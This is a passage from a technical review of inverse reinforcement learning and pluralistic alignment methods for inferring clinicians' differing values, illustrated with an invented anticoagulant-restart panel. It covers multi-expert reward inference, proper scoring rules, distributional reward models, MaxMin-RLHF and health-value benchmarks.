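One round of this is easy to do by hand. In this invented example, Dr Lee and Dr Khan each treat five patients who have had a gut bleed. For every patient, waiting four weeks instead of one lowers the risk of another bleed by 1.5 percentage points and raises the risk of a stroke by 0.5 points. Dr Lee waits for four of the five patients and Dr Khan for one. If a stroke is $w$ times as bad as a bleed, and the developer assumes a consistency of 2, the probability of waiting is

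$$\sigma\left(2\,(1.5 - 0.5w)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The developer first guesses that there are two groups of equal size, one with $w = 2$ and one with $w = 4$. Members of the first group would wait 73.1% of the time and members of the second 26.9%.

| | Dr Lee (waits for 4 of 5) | Dr Khan (waits for 1 of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of these choices if $w = 2$ | 0.731⁴ × 0.269 = 0.077 | 0.731 × 0.269⁴ = 0.004 |
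| Probability of these choices if $w = 4$ | 0.269⁴ × 0.731 = 0.004 | 0.269 × 0.731⁴ = 0.077 |
| Chance of belonging to the $w = 2$ group | 95% | 5% |

That completes the E step. In the M step, the first group gets 95% of Dr Lee's decisions and 5% of Dr Khan's, so its rate of waiting is (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1)/5 ≈ 77%. A weight of $w = 1.78$ produces that rate. By symmetry, the second group's weight becomes 4.22, and each group keeps a share of one half. With further rounds, the weights settle at 1.68 and 4.32.

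The evidence for two groups is still weak. The ten choices are only 1.8 times as probable under the two-group model as under a single reward with $w = 3$, which would make both doctors wait half the time. If each doctor had seen fifty patients and chosen in the same proportions, the ratio would exceed 50 million. The weights also depend on the assumed consistency. If the developer had set it to 1 instead of 2, the same choices would have given weights of 0.37 and 5.63.

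Grouping also needs several decisions from each clinician. If each makes only one, a panel where half the clinicians always wait and half never do would produce the same data as a panel where everyone waits half the time. The ten votes on the anticoagulant therefore can't show whether the panel contains three schools of thought or ten similar people who find the choice close. Hospital records could help distinguish these cases, but only if they identify the doctor who made each decision.

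Even when a method infers several rewards, its policy may follow only their average. For a new case, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues calculate the probability of each group, average the groups' rewards weighted by those probabilities, and find the best policy for the average. If 60% of clinicians belonged to the group with $w = 4.32$ and 40% to the group with $w = 1.68$, the average would be 3.26, which is above 3, so the policy would always restart early. To preserve both views, a developer would have to keep the rewards separate, as plural reward models trained on people's preferences do.

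### Individual rewards and an unknown number of groups

Clinicians may not fall into neat groups. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, give every demonstration its own reward and its own consistency, and assume that both come from distributions which all the demonstrations share:

$$R_m \sim \psi, \qquad c_m \sim \text{Gamma}(g_1, g_2).$$

The method estimates the shared distributions along with the individual values. A clinician with only three recorded decisions would therefore get a reward close to what is typical for colleagues, while one with three hundred could get a very different reward. This makes good use of sparse records, but a clinician with an unusual view needs more data than others before the reward reflects it.

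Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf separate reward from consistency by making each reward function's values add up to 1. Otherwise, doubling every reward and halving the consistency would leave the choices unchanged. They also find the softmax formula hard to justify and offer an alternative in which the developer states beforehand how far from optimal the demonstrators are likely to be. In both versions, the inferred goals depend partly on an assumption about the demonstrators' skill.

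*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) returns to groups but infers their number from the data. Before using a demonstrator's choices, its model assigns the demonstrator to an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or to a new group with probability proportional to a constant $\alpha$. If nine clinicians already form groups of six and three and $\alpha = 1$, the tenth has a 60% chance of joining the larger group, a 30% chance of joining the smaller, and a 10% chance of starting a new one. The fitting procedure then adjusts these chances by how well each group's reward explains the tenth clinician's choices.

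The model was tested on a simulated highway with three drivers who had different goals. The test measured how much value a policy lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one.

| Method | Average loss | Groups found |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reward for each recorded drive | 0.52 | – |
| Expectation-maximisation, up to 3 groups | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| Expectation-maximisation, up to 6 groups | 0.89 | 3.1 |
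| Choi and Kim, two versions | 0.35 and 0.36 | 3.3 and 3.1 |

Expectation-maximisation did worst when the researchers gave it the correct maximum number of groups. It often merged two drivers into one group, and the merged reward suited neither. A developer who assumed too few schools of thought among clinicians could lose a minority view in the same way.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) separates constraints that all experts share from preferences that vary by type of expert. This suits medicine well, since nobody on the panel would double the dose (D), but they disagree about when to restart. The method again needs the number of types in advance, and the paper mentions cancer treatment only as future work.

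### When more experts help

Even perfect data from one expert leaves the reward uncertain. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts who follow a softmax policy like the one above but plan ahead. For any such policy $\pi$, the rewards that explain it are

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

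$T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts, and $\lambda$ sets how random the choices are. The function $v$ can be anything, so the reward has one free parameter per state.

A second expert removes most of this freedom if both experts have the same reward but work under different conditions. Each expert's policy gives an expression for the same $r$, and setting the two expressions equal produces a system of linear equations. Rolland and colleagues prove that it fixes the reward, up to an added constant, exactly when

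$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|\mathcal{A}|}} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|\mathcal{A}|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1,$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions, and each $T^i_a$ the table of chances for action $a$ where expert $i$ works.

A simpler version with two hospitals shows why this helps. Let $h_b$ be the harm of a bleed and $h_s$ the harm of a stroke. At the first hospital, waiting lowers the risk of a bleed by 1.5 points and raises the risk of a stroke by 0.5, and the clinician waits for 38% of patients, which corresponds to log-odds of −0.5. At the second, where patients rebleed more often, waiting lowers the risk of a bleed by 3 points for the same rise in strokes, and the clinician waits for 73%, or log-odds of 1. With a consistency of 1,

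$$1.5h_b - 0.5h_s = -0.5, \qquad 3h_b - 0.5h_s = 1.$$

If the clinicians share a reward, the only solution is $h_b = 1$ and $h_s = 4$. With separate rewards, there are four unknowns and only two equations. The first clinician could have $h_b = 2$ and $h_s = 7$, and the second $h_b = 0.5$ and $h_s = 1$, and both would behave as observed. Each expert with a different reward adds at least as many unknowns as equations, so a developer who expects several goals needs varied decisions for each goal. These can come from clinicians who share the goal but work under different conditions, or from one clinician treating very different patients.

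Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts, however varied, can identify an unrestricted reward if some part of the state changes regardless of everything else, as a patient's age roughly does. Restricting the reward to a few chosen features, such as bleeds and strokes, can make it easier to identify, but the developer then decides in advance what clinicians may care about.

### Skill or preference?

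The hardest question is whether a clinician who departs from the majority is less able or weighs the risks differently. Suppose most clinicians treat a stroke as five times as bad as a bleed and have a consistency of 2. For the patients in the first hospital, they wait 12% of the time. One colleague waits 38% of the time. That colleague could share the majority's goal and follow it less consistently, or be just as consistent and think a stroke only 3.5 times as bad:

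$$0.5\,(1.5 - 0.5 \times 5) = 2\,(1.5 - 0.5 \times 3.5) = -0.5.$$

More varied cases can settle this question. For the patients in the second hospital, the less consistent colleague would wait 56% of the time, while the colleague with different values would wait 92% of the time.

They can't settle it if the errors are systematic. Consider a clinician who thinks a stroke six times as bad as a bleed but always believes that waiting prevents twice as many bleeds as it really does. If waiting truly lowers the risk of a bleed by $\Delta_b$ and raises the risk of a stroke by $\Delta_s$, the log-odds of waiting are

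$$c\,(2\Delta_b - 6\Delta_s) = 2c\,(\Delta_b - 3\Delta_s).$$

The right-hand side describes a clinician who knows the true figures, thinks a stroke is three times as bad, and is twice as consistent. The two clinicians would make the same choices for every possible patient, although one is mistaken and the other has a different view of what matters.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version. It models a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi = p(R)$, and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. A clinician who chose B might care about the patient and choose well, care about nothing and choose B by habit, or want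 to harm the patient but mistakenly choose what helps.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favours the silly ones instead of ruling them out. The habit explanation is among the simplest, because it needs only a description of the behaviour, and the malicious but incompetent clinician is about as simple as the sensible one. Their argument depends on what counts as a reasonable language for describing explanations, which they admit is an open question. Even so, it is hard to avoid their practical conclusion that the developer has to add assumptions about skill or values that the behaviour doesn't contain.

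Written reasoning can replace some of those assumptions. If the mistaken clinician writes that waiting will prevent three bleeds in a hundred patients, and that belief led to the choice, a reviewer can find the error by checking the figure against the studies.

### Learning from clinicians who overrule the AI

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate skill from preference when clinicians override an AI system's advice. In its example, the system advises a drug that guidelines recommend for heart failure. An experienced doctor rejects the advice because the patient's potassium is too high, which is a reason to change the recommendation. A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist without giving such a reason.

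They sort overrides by cause, each with its own remedy.

| Cause of the override | What the developer should update |
|---|---|
| The clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't | The description of the patient |
| The clinician has the same information and disagrees | The reward |
| Time or staffing prevents the recommended action | Nothing |
| A hospital rule requires something else | The description of the organisation |
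| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to do it | The estimate of the clinician's competence |

When clinician $k$ prefers action $a'$ to the recommendation $r$ for a patient in state $s$, the model gives this a probability of

$$P(a' \succ r) = \sigma\left((\beta_0 + \beta_1 \kappa_k)\,[R(s,a') - R(s,r)]\right),$$

leaving out the payment contract, which their full reward also takes as an input. The competence score $\kappa_k$ runs from 0 to 1, so more competent clinicians move the reward further. Training alternates between estimating competence with the reward fixed and updating the reward with competence fixed.

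Singh and colleagues want to prevent what they call suppression bias. If 70% of clinicians override correct but difficult advice because they lack the skill, an ordinary method would learn that the advice is bad. Whether competence weighting prevents this depends on its strength. If the 70% have a competence of 0.2, as in their example, and the others have a competence of 1, the weighted votes favour the correct advice only when

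$$0.3\,(\beta_0 + \beta_1) > 0.7\,(\beta_0 + 0.2\beta_1),$$

which requires $\beta_1$ to be more than 2.5 times $\beta_0$.

The larger problem is how Singh and colleagues estimate competence. They score a clinician highly if the current reward predicts that clinician's decisions well. In the first weeks, all overrides count equally, so the reward would learn from the 70% that the advice is bad. It would then predict the decisions of the 70% better than those of the other 30%, and the next step could rate the 70% as more competent. Starting values based on credentials might prevent this, but they deliberately keep those values loose.

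The same rule can make a legitimate minority look unskilled. The two clinicians who referred the patient with the gut bleed for closure (C) would be hard to predict from a reward that mostly reflects A, so their competence scores would fall and their later decisions would count for less. The plan includes a category for real disagreement, but it sorts overrides partly by whether competent colleagues accepted the advice. Singh and colleagues also state that whatever a fully trained reward fails to explain is, by definition, mainly a matter of capability. With one shared reward, differences in values would therefore be treated as differences in capability.

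Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity and propose to check the trained reward against patients' outcomes, using methods that correct for differences between patients. This check could expose a reward that leads to more strokes and more bleeds, but it couldn't settle a disagreement over how many bleeds are acceptable to prevent one stroke. They also warn that competent clinicians may share a bias, and that a system which stops giving some advice will never learn that the advice was right. They developed the proposal while working on a live system, but they report no test of it on data and say that validation is under way.

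### Trusting, ignoring or inverting an expert

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, did test their method, though only on simulated experts. Each expert compares pairs of behaviours, and all of them share one reward. The probability that expert $k$ prefers behaviour $i$ to behaviour $j$ is

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \sigma\left(\alpha_k\,(R_i - R_j)\right).$$

The trust value $\alpha_k$ is close to 1 for an expert whose answers fit the reward and close to 0 for one who seems to answer at random. It is negative for an expert who is reliably wrong, and the method then treats each of that expert's answers as its opposite.

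Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data can't be used to tell which experts prefer the worse behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust in every expert and a reward of zero everywhere, which lets the larger side set the sign. They describe this as a majority rule that doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The method found the right sign in all 200 runs when three experts were reliable and one tended to prefer the worse behaviour, and the wrong sign in all 200 when those numbers were reversed.

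When most experts are reliable, the method works well on the tasks it was built for. In a simulated robot task with one contrary expert in four, it succeeded about 85% of the time, about twice as often as the best rival method. Training on the true reward succeeded 100% of the time. But in these simulations, an expert who disagrees with the true reward is wrong by definition.

When clinicians disagree, the method could treat a different view as a wrong one. Suppose seven clinicians fear a stroke most and prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons, while three fear a bleed most and prefer B to A in 80%. If the developer asks only about A and B, trust values of 1 for the seven and −1 for the three fit the data perfectly. The method would then count each vote for B from the three as a vote for A.

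Adding easier questions changes the result. Suppose half the comparisons are between A and the double dose (D), and all ten clinicians prefer A in 95% of them. If the reward is held at the values that fit the seven, the best trust value for the other three is about 0.37. The method also reduces the influence of experts with low trust, making influence on the reward proportional to the square of trust, so each comparison from the three would carry about 14% of the weight of one from the seven. The three clinicians hold the same views in both versions, but the method inverts those views in the first and gives them little weight in the second. Comparisons like A against D are useful for finding clinicians who make dangerous errors, but a developer shouldn't use trust values from comparisons of A and B to judge anyone's competence.

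### Multi-expert IRL on hospital records

Clinical studies have applied IRL to the pooled decisions of many doctors, for example in sepsis and mechanical ventilation, according to *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026). Pooling doesn't require a model of how the doctors differ. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes work by Yu and colleagues, who inferred one reward for taking intensive-care patients off ventilators, with seven numbers setting the trade-offs between its parts. Two of their policies matched clinicians' ventilation actions 99.6% and 99.7% of the time. These results show that a policy can copy typical care, but they give little reason to prefer one policy's reward to the other's.

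Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, account for differences between clinicians by treating large departures from the consensus as mistakes. They used a Boston hospital's intensive-care records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. For each condition, they grouped the patients' measurements into 200 states and fitted one maximum-entropy reward to the treatment decisions. They then scored each patient's course of treatment by how far its actions fell short of the best ones under that reward, discarded the worst-scoring half, and fitted the reward again. Keeping 20% or 80% instead of half gave similar trends.

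After pruning, reward rose for patients with low blood pressure generally, but in sepsis the gains were larger for Black patients than for white patients. Bovenzi and colleagues suggest that correcting poor decisions may particularly help some groups. That would be important if it held up, but the gains are in the learned reward, not in survival or recovery.

Two results also cast doubt on the sepsis reward. After pruning, the 25 states with the highest rewards had an average inspired oxygen level of 100%. Patients who need pure oxygen are usually very ill, so it is odd that their states received the highest rewards. The sepsis rewards also changed considerably between the first and second fits.

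Bovenzi and colleagues reason that a course of treatment with some known poor decisions probably contains others. That is plausible for careless treatment, but a clinician with different priorities would also depart from the consensus repeatedly. The method can't distinguish carelessness from different priorities because it scores patients' courses of treatment, not clinicians, and doesn't use clinicians' reasons for their decisions.

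The ten votes on the anticoagulant show how this could exclude a legitimate minority. Under the maximum-entropy reward, A has no shortfall, B falls short by 0.51 and C by 0.92. Discarding the worst-scoring half would remove all three votes for B and both votes for C, so the second fit would use only the five votes for A.

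## Pluralistic alignment applied to clinical judgement

Discarding the decisions furthest from the consensus removes minority views, which researchers in pluralistic alignment try to keep. Most of their work concerns the public's values, so a developer has to check which parts apply to doctors' judgement.

### Three modes and what each would output

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) first distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if it can be verified conclusively or if nearly everyone accepts it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population agrees with it. They call the set of reasonable answers to a question its Overton window, after the political term for the range of policies the public finds acceptable.

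An Overton model presents the full range of reasonable answers, a steerable model answers from a requested perspective, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

| Mode | Output | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Plans A, B and C with the reasons for each, and not D | A list of the reasonable plans |
| Steerable | A if told that the patient fears a stroke most, B if the patient fears another bleed most, perhaps C if the patient wants to avoid long-term anticoagulants | The perspectives on offer, and a test of whether an answer follows from one |
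| Distributional | Over many runs, A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20% | A population and its frequencies |

The Overton mode fits legitimate disagreement best, but it could admit an error to the window simply because many clinicians believe it. Sorensen and colleagues allow a developer to impose further restrictions, and in medicine one would be that an answer must have defensible reasons behind it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give Overton pluralistic answers, whereas an earlier system merged the outputs of several models.

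Steering has to change the reasoning as well as the plan. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which studies models that make decisions for organisations, reports that in one domain, models had similar output accuracy despite very different scores for following the intended process. Likewise, a model told that the patient fears a bleed could recommend B while still treating a stroke as the worse outcome in its trace, and scoring only the plan would not detect this.

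Ordinary training seems to work against the distributional mode. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models before and after alignment training on an international opinion survey, using a distance that is 0 when two sets of answers have the same frequencies. The distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. These models are old and the questions weren't medical, but one would expect training that maximises a fixed reward to cause this kind of narrowing.

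### Rewarding an accurate report of the split

A developer can avoid the narrowing by asking the model to forecast the panel's split and scoring the forecast. Suppose each trace ends with a forecast $q$, which gives the probability that a randomly chosen panellist would pick each plan. The developer draws one panellist at random, who chose plan $k$, and gives the trace a reward of $\ln q_k$. This reward, called the log score, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when the forecast matches the true probabilities.

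If $p$ is the panel's actual split, the expected score is $S(q) = \sum_k p_k \ln q_k$. Since $\ln z \le z - 1$, with equality only at $z = 1$,

$$S(q) - S(p) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k} \;\le\; \sum_k p_k\left(\frac{q_k}{p_k} - 1\right) = \sum_k q_k - 1 \;\le\; 0,$$

where the sums cover the plans that somebody chose. No forecast beats $p$, and any other forecast does worse. For the ten clinicians:

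| Forecast for A, B and C | Expected log score |
|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | −1.030 |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | −1.051 |
| A third each | −1.099 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | −1.280 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | No lower limit |

Without the logarithm, the reward would be $q_k$ itself and the expected reward would be $0.5q_A + 0.3q_B + 0.2q_C$. The best forecast would then be 100% for A, which favours the majority just as aggregate scoring does. The log score has a drawback, though, because a single vote for a plan with a forecast of zero brings an unlimited penalty. The quadratic score, $2q_k - \sum_j q_j^2$, is also proper and stays between −1 and 1.

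A reward like this suits GRPO because all three plans appear in one trace. The policy can still settle on one best output per case, as the earlier proof predicts for any fixed reward, without dropping any of the plans. The developer can use one recorded decision for each of many similar patients, which gives the same expected score as using ten clinicians per patient.

However, the score rewards the model for predicting votes, whether or not those votes are sound. If one of the ten had chosen the double dose after misreading the notes, the highest-scoring forecast would still give D 10%. A developer would need to remove errors before computing the split, or have the model report errors separately.

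Reporting a 5:3:2 split is also different from assigning treatments in those proportions. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the average log score of the experts' own words, so, as Sorensen and colleagues note of this kind of training, it encourages a model to produce answers at the population's frequencies. A model that chose plans this way would give different answers 62% of the time when asked twice about the same patient, and a patient could get C instead of A for reasons unrelated to their illness or wishes. In a clinician, that would be occasion noise. Sampling at the panel's frequencies is more useful for simulating the panel than for choosing treatment. A model that reports the split gives every patient the same information, and the choice can then depend on the patient.

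### What pooled comparisons reward

Many reward models learn from comparisons instead of votes. A rater picks the better of two answers, and the developer fits a reward to these choices with the two-option case of the maximum-entropy formula. Training a policy on this reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what this reward measures when something that influenced the raters is missing from the data. They call the missing information hidden context. In medicine it could be the clinician's identity or what the patient fears. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted reward ranks the options by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the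 other options:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \ne a} P(a \succ b).$$

This count needs full rankings, which the ten votes don't provide. Suppose the clinicians rank the plans as follows, with B's supporters preferring closure to an early restart because they fear bleeding.

| Clinicians | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, C, A, D |
| 2 | C, B, A, D |

A ties with B and with C at five votes each and beats D unanimously, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.67. B gets (0.5 + 0.8 + 1)/3 = 0.77, C gets 0.57 and D gets 0. The pooled reward therefore favours B, although A has the most first choices. This is defensible because all ten clinicians put B first or second. But a developer who switched from counting first choices to using pairwise comparisons would change the recommended treatment, perhaps without noticing.

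The Borda count also has known faults. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that it can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head. If one of C's two supporters adopted the ranking of A's supporters, A would beat both B and C by six to four, but B would still have the higher count, 0.77 against 0.73. Raters can manipulate the count. In the original example, two of A's supporters could put A on top by submitting the ranking A, C, D, B, which falsely places a four-week wait below a double dose.

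A comparison doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one answer. If seven clinicians rate A above B by 0.1 and three rate B above A by 0.5, comparisons favour A by seven to three, but the average rating favours B by 0.08. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average rating from comparisons alone.

### Rewards that are distributions

Their remedy is to have the reward model output a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on comparisons that Anthropic had collected under two instructions, one to pick the more helpful answer and the other to pick the less harmful one. The model wasn't told which instruction applied. The text could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the hidden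 context.

Modelling a distribution of scores also made the reward safer. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that ranked replies by the first percentile of their predicted scores did so 13.4% of the time, though its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower.

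Scoring plans by the low end of the spread does harm, though, when clinicians legitimately disagree. Take two plans with an average score of 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. Their first percentiles are about −0.2 and −3.7, so the second plan scores much lower because clinicians disagree more about it. A developer could use the spread to find contested cases without penalizing the plans for it.

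Estimating the spread is harder than it looks. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models that give each answer a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. Doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't fix the size of the spread. They prove that two extra yes-or-no labels per answer are enough, each recording whether its quality exceeds a threshold. If a share $q_1$ of raters place the answer above the lower threshold $\tau_1$, a share $q_2$ place it above the higher threshold $\tau_2$, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, then

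$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

Clinicians could supply these labels by saying whether they would accept a plan from a competent colleague and whether they would recommend it themselves. If the thresholds for accepting and recommending are 0 and 1, a plan that 69% accept and 31% recommend has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A plan that 60% accept and 40% recommend has the same mean but twice the standard deviation.

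A small reward model trained on one set of split human preferences scored 73.2% on a standard benchmark without the labels and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them, though a second benchmark showed no clear gain. The labels came from another reward model or an AI judge, so the experiments don't show that the estimated spread matches the spread among people.

A mean and a standard deviation also can't describe raters who split into two groups, because a normal curve has only one peak. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) remove this limit in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Their model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Repeating this 32 times gives a set of scores that can cluster in several places. They compared these sets with ratings from 0 to 4 that several people gave the same chatbot answers. For helpfulness, ratings of the same answer differed by two points or more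 for 43.5% of answers.

The model's scores were closer to the real helpfulness ratings than a single overall distribution applied to every answer was, by all three distance measures. For correctness, they were closer by one measure and further away by the other two. The model produced separated clusters for 37.6% of answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63.2% of answers that received both low and high ratings.

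That signal is real but weak for any single case. Clusters appeared on 55.5% of the answers whose ratings differed by two points or more. If these rates describe the same set of answers, the presence of clusters raises the chance of such a difference only from 43% to about 53%. The raters weren't clinicians, and neither study tested whether their disagreements were considered or careless. A hospital that wants to know which cases divide its doctors would still have to ask several of them.

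### Raising the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, keep a separate reward for each group of raters. They prove that a policy trained on one pooled reward must fall short of what a group wants, by an amount whose lower bound grows as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. Their method sorts raters into groups by expectation-maximisation and then trains the policy on whichever group is currently worst off:

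$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R_u(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $R_u$ is group $u$'s reward and the last term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In one experiment, GPT-4 played raters with two opposing sets of preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the majority was ten times larger, its accuracy for the minority fell to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. A policy trained on the reward from these unequal groups beat the starting model 55.1% of the time by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's, compared with 57.5% and 60.0% for MaxMin. However, the MaxMin raters appear to have been evenly divided, so the fair comparison is with a single reward trained on equal groups, which scored 56.0% and 52.0%. MaxMin's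 gain over that is smaller, and it was measured on only 50 prompts. *MPO* (2025) reports that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

An earlier experiment paired raters who wanted positive film reviews with raters who wanted short ones. A review can be both positive and short, but a patient can't restart a drug both after one week and after four. Under the invented rubrics from earlier, A scores 0.9 for clinicians who fear a stroke and 0.5 for those who fear a bleed, and B's scores are the reverse. A policy that recommends A with probability $a$ therefore has an expected score of $0.5 + 0.4a$ for the first group and $0.9 - 0.4a$ for the second. The lower of the two scores is highest at $a = 0.5$, where both groups get 0.7.

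MaxMin would therefore choose A or B with equal probability, even if one group made up 90% of the panel. This protects the minority, but it leaves each patient's treatment to chance and doesn't reproduce the panel's split. A trace in which the model asks what the patient fears and chooses accordingly would do better if both groups scored it above 0.7. MaxMin also protects any group the developer includes, even one that prefers a dangerous plan.

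### Two studies of the public's health values

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) is the first health benchmark for all three modes. It has 13,601 short situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions, drawn from existing surveys, polls and collections of moral dilemmas. A language model selected the health-related ones, and human checkers agreed that about 80% of a sample were about health. For the Overton mode, a program measures what percentage of the relevant values an answer covers. For the situation "abstain from vaccination", these values are health, autonomy and the duty to protect others.

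Shetty and colleagues tested eight models. On every aligned model, a prompt that asked for several perspectives covered more values than Modular Pluralism, a system in which a main model combines answers from models trained on particular communities.

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proposed EthosAgents as an improvement. For each situation, a model invents six personas, such as a public health official with a duty to reduce harm across the population. Another model answers as each persona, and the main model merges the answers. The paper compared EthosAgents with the plain models and with Modular Pluralism, but not with the simple prompt. The table adds that comparison, using the figures from *VITAL*.

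| Model | Plain | Simple prompt | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama2-7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Llama2-13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

EthosAgents covered more values than the simple prompt on three models and fewer on four. On Gemma and ChatGPT, it covered fewer than the plain model. It did better in the other modes, coming closest to the survey frequencies on every model and adopting the requested perspective most accurately on six of the seven, 58% to 67% of the time. The steerable questions had 2.3 options on average, so random guessing would be right at least 40% of the time.

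Neither study tested professional judgement. The views in *VITAL* come from the public, and the personas in EthosAgents are a model's guesses about what such people think. Public opinion is the right source for some clinical questions. A survey can help show how bad people think a stroke is compared with a bleed, but it can't show whether an ulcer heals within a week.

In a study of public opinion, the model should reproduce the share of people who hold a view. The share of a clinical panel that chose a plan, however, is only weak evidence about the plan's merits, and a new trial could make the most popular plan indefensible. So a model could do well on *VITAL* and still be unable to tell plan C from plan D.

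### Inferring values from clinical decisions

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. In one, a doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. Physicians reviewed 110 candidate cases and rejected 60, leaving these 50. Twenty-five US physicians then each answered every case once, and twelve language models, all now superseded, each answered every case ten times.

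The physicians disagreed a great deal, with a kappa of 0.244. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Each model's answers varied little when a case was repeated. Eleven of the twelve models gave the same answer all ten times on at least half the cases, and the answers varied no more on cases that divided the physicians than on the others. The models' written explanations were broader, mentioning on average 86% of the values at stake on both sides before settling on one side.

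This shows that repeated answers from one model can't replace a panel of physicians. It doesn't show that a model is more rigid than a doctor, because no physician was asked the same question ten times, and one who answered consistently would look just like the models. Chandak and colleagues worry mainly about scale, since a widely used model applies the same priorities to every patient, while a patient who sees a doctor can get a second opinion from another with different priorities.

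To infer those priorities, they labelled each option as promoting, violating or not affecting four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. If $\Delta_{i,v}$ is the difference between the two options of case $i$ on principle $v$, scored +1, 0 or −1 for each option, they fit

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_{i,v},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that favour the first option. They then convert the weights $w_v$ into percentages. Autonomy received 43.7% of the physicians' combined weight, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for four models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro). These four were further from the physicians' combined profile than 95% of individual physicians were. The other eight fell within the physicians' range.

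The percentages depend heavily on the labels. When eight other physicians relabelled the cases, the top principle stayed the same for only six of the twelve models, and the full ranking of principles for only two. The ordering of models by distance from the physicians was more stable, so the finding that some models are unusual is better supported than claims about what a particular model values most. The dilemmas also hold the facts fixed and test ethical judgement. Clinicians who choose between A and B may disagree about how fast the ulcer heals, and this method would count that as a difference in values.

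### False balance, flattery and recruitment

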